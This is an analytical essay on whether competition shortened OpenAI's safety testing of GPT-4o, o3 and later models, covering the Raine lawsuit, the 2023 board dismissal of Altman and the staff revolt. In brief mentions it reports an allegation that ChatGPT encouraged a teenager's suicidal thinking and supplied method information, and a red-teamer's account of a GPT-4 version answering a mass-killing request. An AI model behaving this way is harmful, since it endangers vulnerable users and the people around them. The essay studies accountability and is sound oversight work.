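Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, his parents allege that the company planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new Gemini model the next day. They give no source for this. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

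There is better evidence that OpenAI compressed its testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with the matter who said some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

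OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." The team had prepared for weeks with dry runs and had scheduled human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, that the panel would have little time to analyse them.

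OpenAI also had a fallback plan, which the preparedness team agreed on in April with Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This safeguard gave OpenAI an alternative to releasing a model that had failed, but it kept the May launch date fixed and gave testers no more time.

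Both sides agree that testing was rushed but disagree about whether it was inadequate. Employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report that anyone skipped a test. Too little time to review the results may matter as much as too little time to test, because a company can finish every test on schedule and still misread the results.

The Post did not say why OpenAI's leaders had chosen the date or mention Google's conference. The Raines' lawyers rely on the Post for much of what they say about testing, but their complaint goes further. It alleges that OpenAI had planned months of evaluation, that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time, and that OpenAI chose the date because of Google.

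The public had to wait longer for the full assessment of GPT-4o, which OpenAI published in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The card set out a rule that only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards could go into use.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines filed their lawsuit in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thinking and gave him practical information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI released the model without adequate testing to win the AI race. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuits Over ChatGPT’s Safety Failures*, an anonymous summary of reporting by Ars Technica, the company says the chat logs show that Adam had struggled for years and ignored more than 100 warnings to seek help. It also says he broke its terms of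 use.

The case is still unresolved. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) considered a request to combine it with similar lawsuits, which the Raines opposed. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says that a judge in San Francisco will now handle the cases together because they raise common questions of law and fact. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* said the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

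Even if the Raines win, the verdict may not show that competition with Google caused the harm. Showing this would require evidence that Google's plans changed the launch date, that the new date led OpenAI to drop tests, that those tests would have found the fault, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it. A jury could find OpenAI liable for a badly designed product without deciding any of these points.

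The rushed tests that the Post described covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so another month of that testing might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal teenager.

The Raines' lawyers make a more specific criticism, based on the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, recording its answer to one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions in these tests, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could sometimes be "less reliable in long interactions".

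If the lawyers are right, the design of OpenAI's tests was flawed. A second month of testing with single prompts would probably have produced the same perfect score, so more time would have helped only if staff had used it to try longer conversations. A rushed team may be less likely to question its methods, but a team with enough time can miss the same flaw.

Other parts of the complaint suggest causes other than the launch date. The family says that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests with instructions to keep the conversation going and offer support. The lawyers argue that the rush left the new instructions contradictory, but they also blame a revision from February 2025, nine months after Google's conference. GPT-4o had been in use for 11 months when Adam died, which gave OpenAI much more time to find the fault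 than any test period before launch would have.

### DeepSeek and the Financial Times report, 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model R1 alarmed American developers. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive on X, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was publicly saying that a rival had affected the company's schedule, but he did not say which releases he meant, how far OpenAI would move them or whether testers would lose any time.

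On 11 April, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

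City AM also reports that some researchers thought OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. This is more worrying than the number of days spent on testing, because faster computers can let a company run the same tests in less time but can't make up for a failure to look carefully for a danger.

Sources in the story said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) names DeepSeek instead. Testers know how long they had to test, but they may only be guessing why executives chose a release date. The articles that repeated the story add little evidence, since they all rely on the same eight people.

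OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which had a new clause about risky releases by rivals. Neither answer shows that testers completed the same work in less time. A former employee told Obsolete that even people inside OpenAI had difficulty getting information about safety procedures: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

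The report is good evidence that test periods became much shorter and moderate evidence that the tests became less thorough. It does not connect o3 to any injury or attack.

### The "code red" after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several tests. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, delaying work on advertising and AI agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) noted in Fortune that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

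According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.2, later in December but had moved it up to the 9th to close the gap with Google. The model came out on 11 December. If The Verge's sources were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by three weeks at most.

OpenAI rejected this explanation. Executives told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3 and that the company was working on several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) points out that some customers had been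 testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have finished GPT-5.2 in November, planned to launch it in late December and then decided not to wait. In that case, Google affected the launch date but did not cause OpenAI to build the model. Simo's statement is harder to reconcile with The Verge's report because she was speaking about that week.

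It is less clear whether the earlier date reduced safety testing. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, but does not say they wanted it for safety work. The customers who tried the model early, such as Shopify and Zoom, mainly checked how well it did their work. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 had improved on nearly every dimension of safety, including its handling of self-harm.

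The memo is weak evidence that OpenAI panicked. The company had declared code reds before, and in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described them as a way to focus effort on one topic. The threat also turned out to be smaller than Altman had feared. He expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to respond before it knew how serious the threat was, as it did with the Anthropic rumour in 2022.

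### The 2026 models

There is less evidence about 2026, and most of it concerns how OpenAI released its models, not how long it tested them. In June, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, according to The Information. In a memo, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April.

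The government affected the release of GPT-5.6 more visibly than any competitor did. Speed was still a goal, since Altman presented the preview as the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. OpenAI later delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain if rivals can only speed up its releases.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". Launches can follow each other this closely without rushed testing. A developer with several models in preparation can finish building and testing one, then hold it until a rival launches. The rival's release then determines the launch date without shortening the tests.

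OpenAI also reacts quickly to Anthropic on matters other than models. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could be ready in time. They said he told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said the leadership later agreed on the timing, and Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush. The episode makes the account of ChatGPT's launch more believable, but it is not direct evidence about whether OpenAI cut its safety tests.

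### Why fewer days may not mean less safety

The number of days before a launch is a poor measure of how much testing a company did, because the amount done each day depends on automation and the number of testers. A computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model in the time a person takes to ask a few dozen. The week spent on GPT-4o involved evaluators in several cities, who could do far more in that time than two people in one office. Days are a better measure of work that is hard to automate, such as inventing new attacks or thinking about an unexpected result.

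OpenAI also releases models much more often than it did in 2023. GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after GPT-5.1, so testers had a similar model to start from and could concentrate on what had changed. Spending six months testing each small update would make little sense.

The detection formula from Bova and his co-authors shows how frequent releases can make up for shorter tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models pass a danger threshold and end up one unit beyond it. If the developer gets there in a single release, with tests of sensitivity 1, testers miss the crossing 37% of the time. Now suppose that it gets there in four equal steps and tests each model separately. The models are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 unit past the threshold, which add up to 2.5. The chance of missing the danger all four times is

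exp(−*k* × 2.5)

where *k* is the sensitivity of the tests at each step.

| Releases | Sensitivity of each round of tests | Chance that testers never notice |
|---|---|---|
| One large | 1 | 37% |
| Four small | 1 | 8% |
| Four small | 0.4 | 37% |
| Four small | 0.25 | 54% |

The developer can therefore cut the sensitivity of each round by more than half and still do as well as it would with one large release, but it does worse if it cuts sensitivity to a quarter. Nobody knows how many days of testing correspond to a given sensitivity, so the table cannot show whether OpenAI does better or worse than it would with one large release.

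The calculation also assumes that each round of testing has an independent chance of catching the problem. If testers use the same flawed method every time, they may miss the same danger in all four rounds. For example, testers who ask only single questions could repeatedly miss a fault that appears only in long conversations. Even if a later round catches the problem, the public may already be using an earlier model that had crossed the threshold.

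### Records that could settle the question

OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a dated log for each release. A useful one would contain:

- the first planned launch date, and every later change with the reason for it
- the tests that staff planned before anyone moved the date
- the day when testers received each version of the model, and the day when they finished each test
- any tests they shortened or dropped, and who agreed to this
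- the problems still unsolved at launch, and any requests for more time

With such a log, investigators could judge each part of the claim separately. If OpenAI brought a release date forward the day after learning of a rival's launch but staff still completed every planned test, the rival set the schedule without weakening the checks. If the list of tests shrank while the date stayed the same, the cause was more likely the budget or a management decision. Investigators would also need test lists from several releases, because a company under pressure for years may plan fewer tests from the start.

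The log alone would not be enough to tell whether a dropped test would have prevented harm. Testers would also have to run that test on a saved copy of the released model. OpenAI did something similar more than a year after launching GPT-4o, when it retested the model with longer conversations.

Embedded evaluators could keep such a log as the work happened, which would be more reliable than people's memories years later. For GPT-4o, the lawsuits may be a more likely source of evidence. OpenAI has already given the court transcripts of Adam Raine's chats with the model. These show the model's replies, but checking the allegation about Google would require launch plans and internal messages from the spring of 2024.

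## What OpenAI's board objected to in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that they had lost confidence in his ability to lead the company. The board gave no examples, and it did not mention an unsafe product, a skipped test or a premature launch.

Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman, as did Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora. Their reasons came out gradually, through anonymous press reports, an interview Toner gave in May 2024 and evidence in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

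If the directors fired Altman because he was hurrying to beat rivals, the dispute was about competition from the start, but if they fired him because they could not believe what he told them, competition may have mattered only later, when they tried to keep their decision from being reversed.

### A year of collected complaints

Toner told the court in a recorded deposition that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors saw a pattern of problems with his honesty and of resistance to their oversight. Toner traced the decision to Sutskever, who had come to her with his own concerns.

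Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an earlier deposition, in October 2025, he said he had waited because he thought removing Altman was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Several directors then left in quick succession, for various reasons, which gave him the opportunity. The timing of the firing is therefore poor evidence that any particular launch provoked it.

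In the autumn of 2023, the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

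In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of these documents in the New Yorker. They described a dossier of about 70 pages, which contained annotated internal messages, documents and photos, and allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety. They also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The reporters called the collected memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever had also written a critical memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which may explain why the New Yorker's dossier was longer than 52 pages.

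The dossier is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He also had a grievance against Altman, who had reduced his role in October 2023. The memo complained that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

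Murati has since testified under oath. She said Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Her testimony makes the central accusation more credible than it was when it rested on Sutskever's memo. But these executives mostly described how Altman treated colleagues. The lawyers at Sutskever's deposition went through several headings from the memo, such as "Pitting People Against Each Other" and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Only one concerned a safety review, and none concerned the speed of development.

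### Learning about ChatGPT from Twitter

Toner gave her fullest public account on the TED AI Show in May 2024. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript. Her first example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI didn't tell the board in advance, and the directors found out on Twitter.

Altman has not disputed this. He replied that ChatGPT was meant to be low-key research, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had often talked with the board about plans for releasing OpenAI's models. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which sceptically checks each of Toner's claims, finds this one true but not clearly important. It notes that when some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. Nobody has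 shown that the board had a rule requiring Altman to announce such launches.

Altman's explanation is plausible, because almost nobody expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But it is hard to reconcile with reports that he told staff to rush the product out before Anthropic could launch a chatbot. If he thought the launch was urgent enough to change the company's plans, he could have mentioned it to the directors.

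The directors also knew little about GPT-4 before its release. Nathan Labenz, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, describes his two months as an outside red-teamer in 2022. He found the exercise disappointing, with about 30 participants, only half of whom were engaged. OpenAI expected one version of GPT-4 to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4, but that the next generation might be too dangerous without better safety work.

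OpenAI would not tell Labenz whether GPT-4 had to meet any conditions before release, so he approached a board member. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, even though Labenz had received access as a customer more than two months earlier. OpenAI then dropped him from the test group for talking to outsiders. When the board member asked about him, staff told her he was not to be trusted.

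Labenz blames the director for not trying the model and thinks Altman may have failed to make clear how much attention it needed. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates a problem with the board's oversight, because the director had to rely on the company's staff to tell her whether to trust a critic of their safety work.

### Missing approvals for GPT-4

Altman reportedly assured the board that features of GPT-4 had passed safety review when some of them had not. This complaint is more serious than the one about ChatGPT because it concerns a false assurance about safety, not just an omission. Toner said more generally that Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, so the directors could not tell how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

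In an interview later that month, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but he did not respond in detail to her complaint about safety processes. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* notes that Toner offered no documents or further details to support this complaint. It is plausible and important, but the public still cannot check which features lacked approval or whether Altman knew this when he spoke.

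Another complaint involved Microsoft, which reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, its joint review panel with OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. The board had no authority over the people at Microsoft who ran it.

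Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's policy and AGI-readiness teams, testified that she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably", TechCrunch reported. On this view, a skipped review matters even if the model turns out to be harmless, because a company that ignores its procedures for a fairly safe model may also ignore them for a dangerous one. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI was more careful than Musk's xAI.

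DSB approval was not strong evidence of safety. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Skipping such a review may have added little danger in 2022 or 2023, but it is hard for a company to improve a review that its staff and partners feel free to skip.

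### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best-documented complaint concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that Altman announced at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before his removal. Murati testified that Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she called his statement false.

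Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. She found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo missed its review. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released it without one. But Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, a brief summary of the testimony, reports that Murati made sure the model went through the DSB anyway. Sutskever did not know, and he admitted that he also had no first-hand knowledge of whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, although he said of his belief in 2023, "I thought I knew it."

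If Murati did send the model to the DSB, the safeguard worked, but only because she did not rely on what Altman, the chief executive, had told her. In that case the board had evidence that Altman had misled a senior colleague about safety, but not that the public had used an unreviewed model. If Molo was right, OpenAI skipped a safety step and also misreported it.

Kwon and Altman may also have remembered or described their discussions differently. A general counsel can say that a review is not legally required but that the company should do it anyway, and a chief executive in a hurry may hear only the first part. Such a misunderstanding is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that Altman had not told the truth. But Sutskever never asked Kwon about the accusation before putting it in his memo.

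Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified for Musk's side that a board could not accept such conduct from its chief executive. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), his opinion assumed that Molo would prove the facts. His testimony therefore supports the board's reaction if Altman lied, but it is not evidence that he did.

### The quarrel over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published the paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. It appeared while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI, and Altman told Toner she had harmed the company. Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

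The New York Times reported in 2023 that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal described the same events more cautiously, reporting that Altman had left one director with a misleading impression of what another thought. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* points out that the anonymous sources for these stories could have been Toner and McCauley themselves. Altman's statement that he disagreed with Toner's recollection presumably covers this accusation too.

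Altman had some reason to be angry with Toner. Sutskever testified that he had found her paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and that he had at one point supported removing her. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. These positions were consistent, because a director may deserve to be removed even if the chief executive misleads her colleagues about who wants her removed.

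The attempt to remove Toner also threatened the directors' ability to act. Four of the six directors voted against Altman. Without Toner, the other three would still have been a majority of five. But if a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, they would have been only half the board, and Altman would have kept his job.

This complaint was the one most closely tied to a competitor, because Altman was upset that Toner, a director, had praised Anthropic at OpenAI's expense in a published paper. Toner said that the paper's content was unrelated to the firing, and that the board was already seriously discussing removing Altman when he tried to push her out. Competition may still have made the quarrel worse, since praise for a rival can influence customers, recruits and regulators.

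### What the official review concluded

On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of their findings. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of a loss of trust between them. The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

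Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, called Altman's firing "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Emmett Shear, whom the old board had appointed interim chief executive two days after the firing, had also denied that a disagreement about safety was the reason. Shear was not there when the directors made their decision, but they had just hired him, and he had little motive to protect Altman.

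The finding about pace is the most direct evidence that the directors were not trying to slow OpenAI down. Toner's interview and Sutskever's testimony are consistent with it. In their accounts, the directors complained that Altman hid things and manipulated people, and neither Toner nor Sutskever says the board wanted a later launch date.

OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review lists concerns that did not lead to the firing, including product safety and the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners. The list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, so the lawyers accepted that the directors had acted over Altman's lack of candour. A complaint about candour can still be partly about safety. An airline's board could fire a chief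 executive for falsely telling it that mechanics had inspected every plane, without believing that any plane was unsafe, but safety would still be a large part of why the lie mattered.

WilmerHale also criticised the old board, finding that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. Testimony at the trial supports this. According to Lopatto, Toner said that neither Altman nor Brockman had been able to give his side, and that the board had not looked at their personnel files. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Toner said the directors acted this way because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known.

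According to the summary, the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though it could still have had good grounds to do so. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took the phrase to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim.

Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* that OpenAI had not shown the report to employees, journalists or the public. The New Yorker later reported that the investigation had produced no written report, which surprised many employees. Altman recalled that new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* argues that companies usually keep internal investigations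 private, and warns that the new board would have written the summary to suit its own aims.

D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman and had probably asked for Sutskever's memo, was still on the board in March 2024 when it expressed full confidence in Altman. Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. D'Angelo has not publicly explained why he changed his position. He may have learned that some of the accusations were wrong, or he may have decided that OpenAI would be worse off without Altman even if they were true.

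### What the trial did and did not decide

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Altman had testified that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury could reach its verdict without deciding whom to believe, so the verdict leaves open whether Altman misled his board.

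Witnesses at the trial faced penalties for lying, which makes their testimony better evidence than anonymous quotations, but several had interests in the outcome. Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, and Murati and Sutskever had left to start their own AI companies. Sutskever also still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which gave him a reason not to damage it, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties make it significant that he confirmed under oath that he had written the memo and that it reflected his view at the time.

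The trial was also poorly suited to establishing how dangerous the models were. The judge ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the trial's scope, and the lawyers spent much of their time on Musk's donations and OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. The testimony about safety reviews is useful mainly as evidence of whether Altman told colleagues the truth about them.

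### Whether haste explains the missing reviews

The evidence best fits the view that the board fired Altman because it doubted his candour, and that safety was one of the main subjects on which it needed him to be candid. The directors were legally responsible for OpenAI's mission, so they had to know whether its safety procedures worked. They were also concerned about the attempt to remove Toner and about falsehoods Altman allegedly told colleagues about their roles, and no one has shown that the safety complaints alone would have led them to fire him.

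Some early reports gave more weight to speed. The journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath reported that opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit reached a crisis point at the developer conference. Sutskever and his allies also reportedly opposed Altman's efforts to raise billions of dollars for a new chip business. Other reports linked the firing to Q*, a secret research project on mathematical reasoning that some staff considered a breakthrough. Toner mentioned none of these issues in her account of the firing, although she said she could not share every example.

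The board's choice of Shear does not show whether it wanted to slow down. Labenz noted that Shear had described AGI as a danger on the way to progress, a view that would have appealed to directors who thought OpenAI was moving too fast. But Shear also wanted to keep selling OpenAI's products, and the board supported this.

On the weekend after the firing, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger that would have ended the rivalry between the two companies and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Toner testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto. OpenAI's lawyers asked about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic, implying that these might explain her support. She had been associated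 with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei.

A merger with Anthropic would have fit OpenAI's old promise to join a careful competitor instead of racing it. But the directors discussed it only after they had fired Altman and the company was in crisis. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic saw practical obstacles. The episode suggests that some directors cared less than Altman did about staying ahead of Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they fired him for trying to.

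It is unclear why the reviews were missing. Haste is a weak explanation for the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT, since emailing six people takes a few minutes. Competition could be part of the reason if Altman feared that a director would ask for a delay. His own explanation, that the launch seemed too minor to report, does not involve that fear.

It is harder to tell whether rivalry led Microsoft to run the India test without the DSB's approval. Microsoft may have wanted to try GPT-4 before Google had anything similar, or its staff may not have known or cared that the DSB had to approve the test. Showing that rivalry was the cause would require messages from the people who ran the test. Similar evidence would be needed for the GPT-4 features, because an executive can mistakenly claim approval that does not exist, or do so to save time or avoid an argument.

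GPT-4 Turbo is the most plausible case of a deadline threatening a safety review. OpenAI had fixed the date of its developer conference in advance, so a late DSB review could have spoiled the main announcement. A few days after the firing, Labenz, who had no inside information, speculated that Altman might have accepted a weaker review in order to "ship something on time and ahead of the competition". Murati's testimony gives her account of what Altman told her but doesn't establish why he said it. Even if he was worried about the deadline, that wouldn't show that competition was the cause, because OpenAI had chosen the date itself and a company without competitors can also be reluctant to disappoint an audience.

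OpenAI has publicly blamed haste for only one of the arrangements Toner complained about, and that arrangement was unrelated to safety. Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and Toner said he had not told the board that he owned it. OpenAI later said it had put the fund in his name because it wanted to start quickly and this was the easiest way. It said he had no financial interest in the fund, and it transferred ownership in 2024.

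## Why the board gave way, and what boards can do now

Four of OpenAI's six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone else stay. By the following Monday almost the entire staff was threatening to leave for Microsoft, and two days later Altman had his job back.

The five days make most sense as a bargaining problem. In a negotiation, the side that would suffer less if the talks collapsed can demand more. If these talks had collapsed, the directors would have kept a company with very few employees, while Altman and his supporters had somewhere else to go.

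### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors dismissed Altman by video call at about noon on Friday 17 November 2023, with five to ten minutes' warning. Microsoft learned of it a minute before the public announcement, and other investors got no notice. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including research director Jakub Pachocki. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

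On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, The Verge reported, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and two other executives pushed for a new board, but the directors looked for another leader instead. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, and the approach to Anthropic about a merger failed. The directors then hired Emmett Shear, who used to run the video-streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were quitting.

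On Monday Microsoft said that Altman would lead a new AI research team there, with Brockman, Pachocki and others. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, signed it too and apologised publicly.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday that reversed Altman's firing but gave the old directors some concessions. D'Angelo remained a director, on a new interim board with Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

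The board had nearly given in on Saturday, two days before the letter and Microsoft's announcement, so neither can be the whole explanation. But staff could already imagine working for Altman elsewhere. The Information reported that he was planning a new AI company with Brockman, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla was interested in backing it.

### Why the threat to leave was believable

Signing a letter is much easier than quitting, so the directors had to guess how many of the 745 signatories would actually leave. The number depended partly on what each employee expected the others to do.

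Suppose that a job at an intact OpenAI is worth *S* to an employee and a job elsewhere is worth *M*. If a fraction *n* of the staff leaves, OpenAI becomes a worse place to work and its shares lose value, so staying is worth only *S* × (1 − *n*). The employee should leave if

*n* > 1 − *M* / *S*

If the outside job is worth 60% as much as the old one, the employee leaves when they expect more than 40% of colleagues to go. If it is worth only 20% as much, that threshold rises to 80%.

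Ninety-seven percent of the staff signed the letter. If they all meant what they had signed, even an outside job worth a twentieth of the old one would have been good enough to make leaving worthwhile. An outside offer mattered most to the first people to sign, who could not yet count on others joining them. Microsoft had assured them of jobs, but it promised to match their OpenAI salaries only after the letter. A similar promise from Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, also came after the letter.

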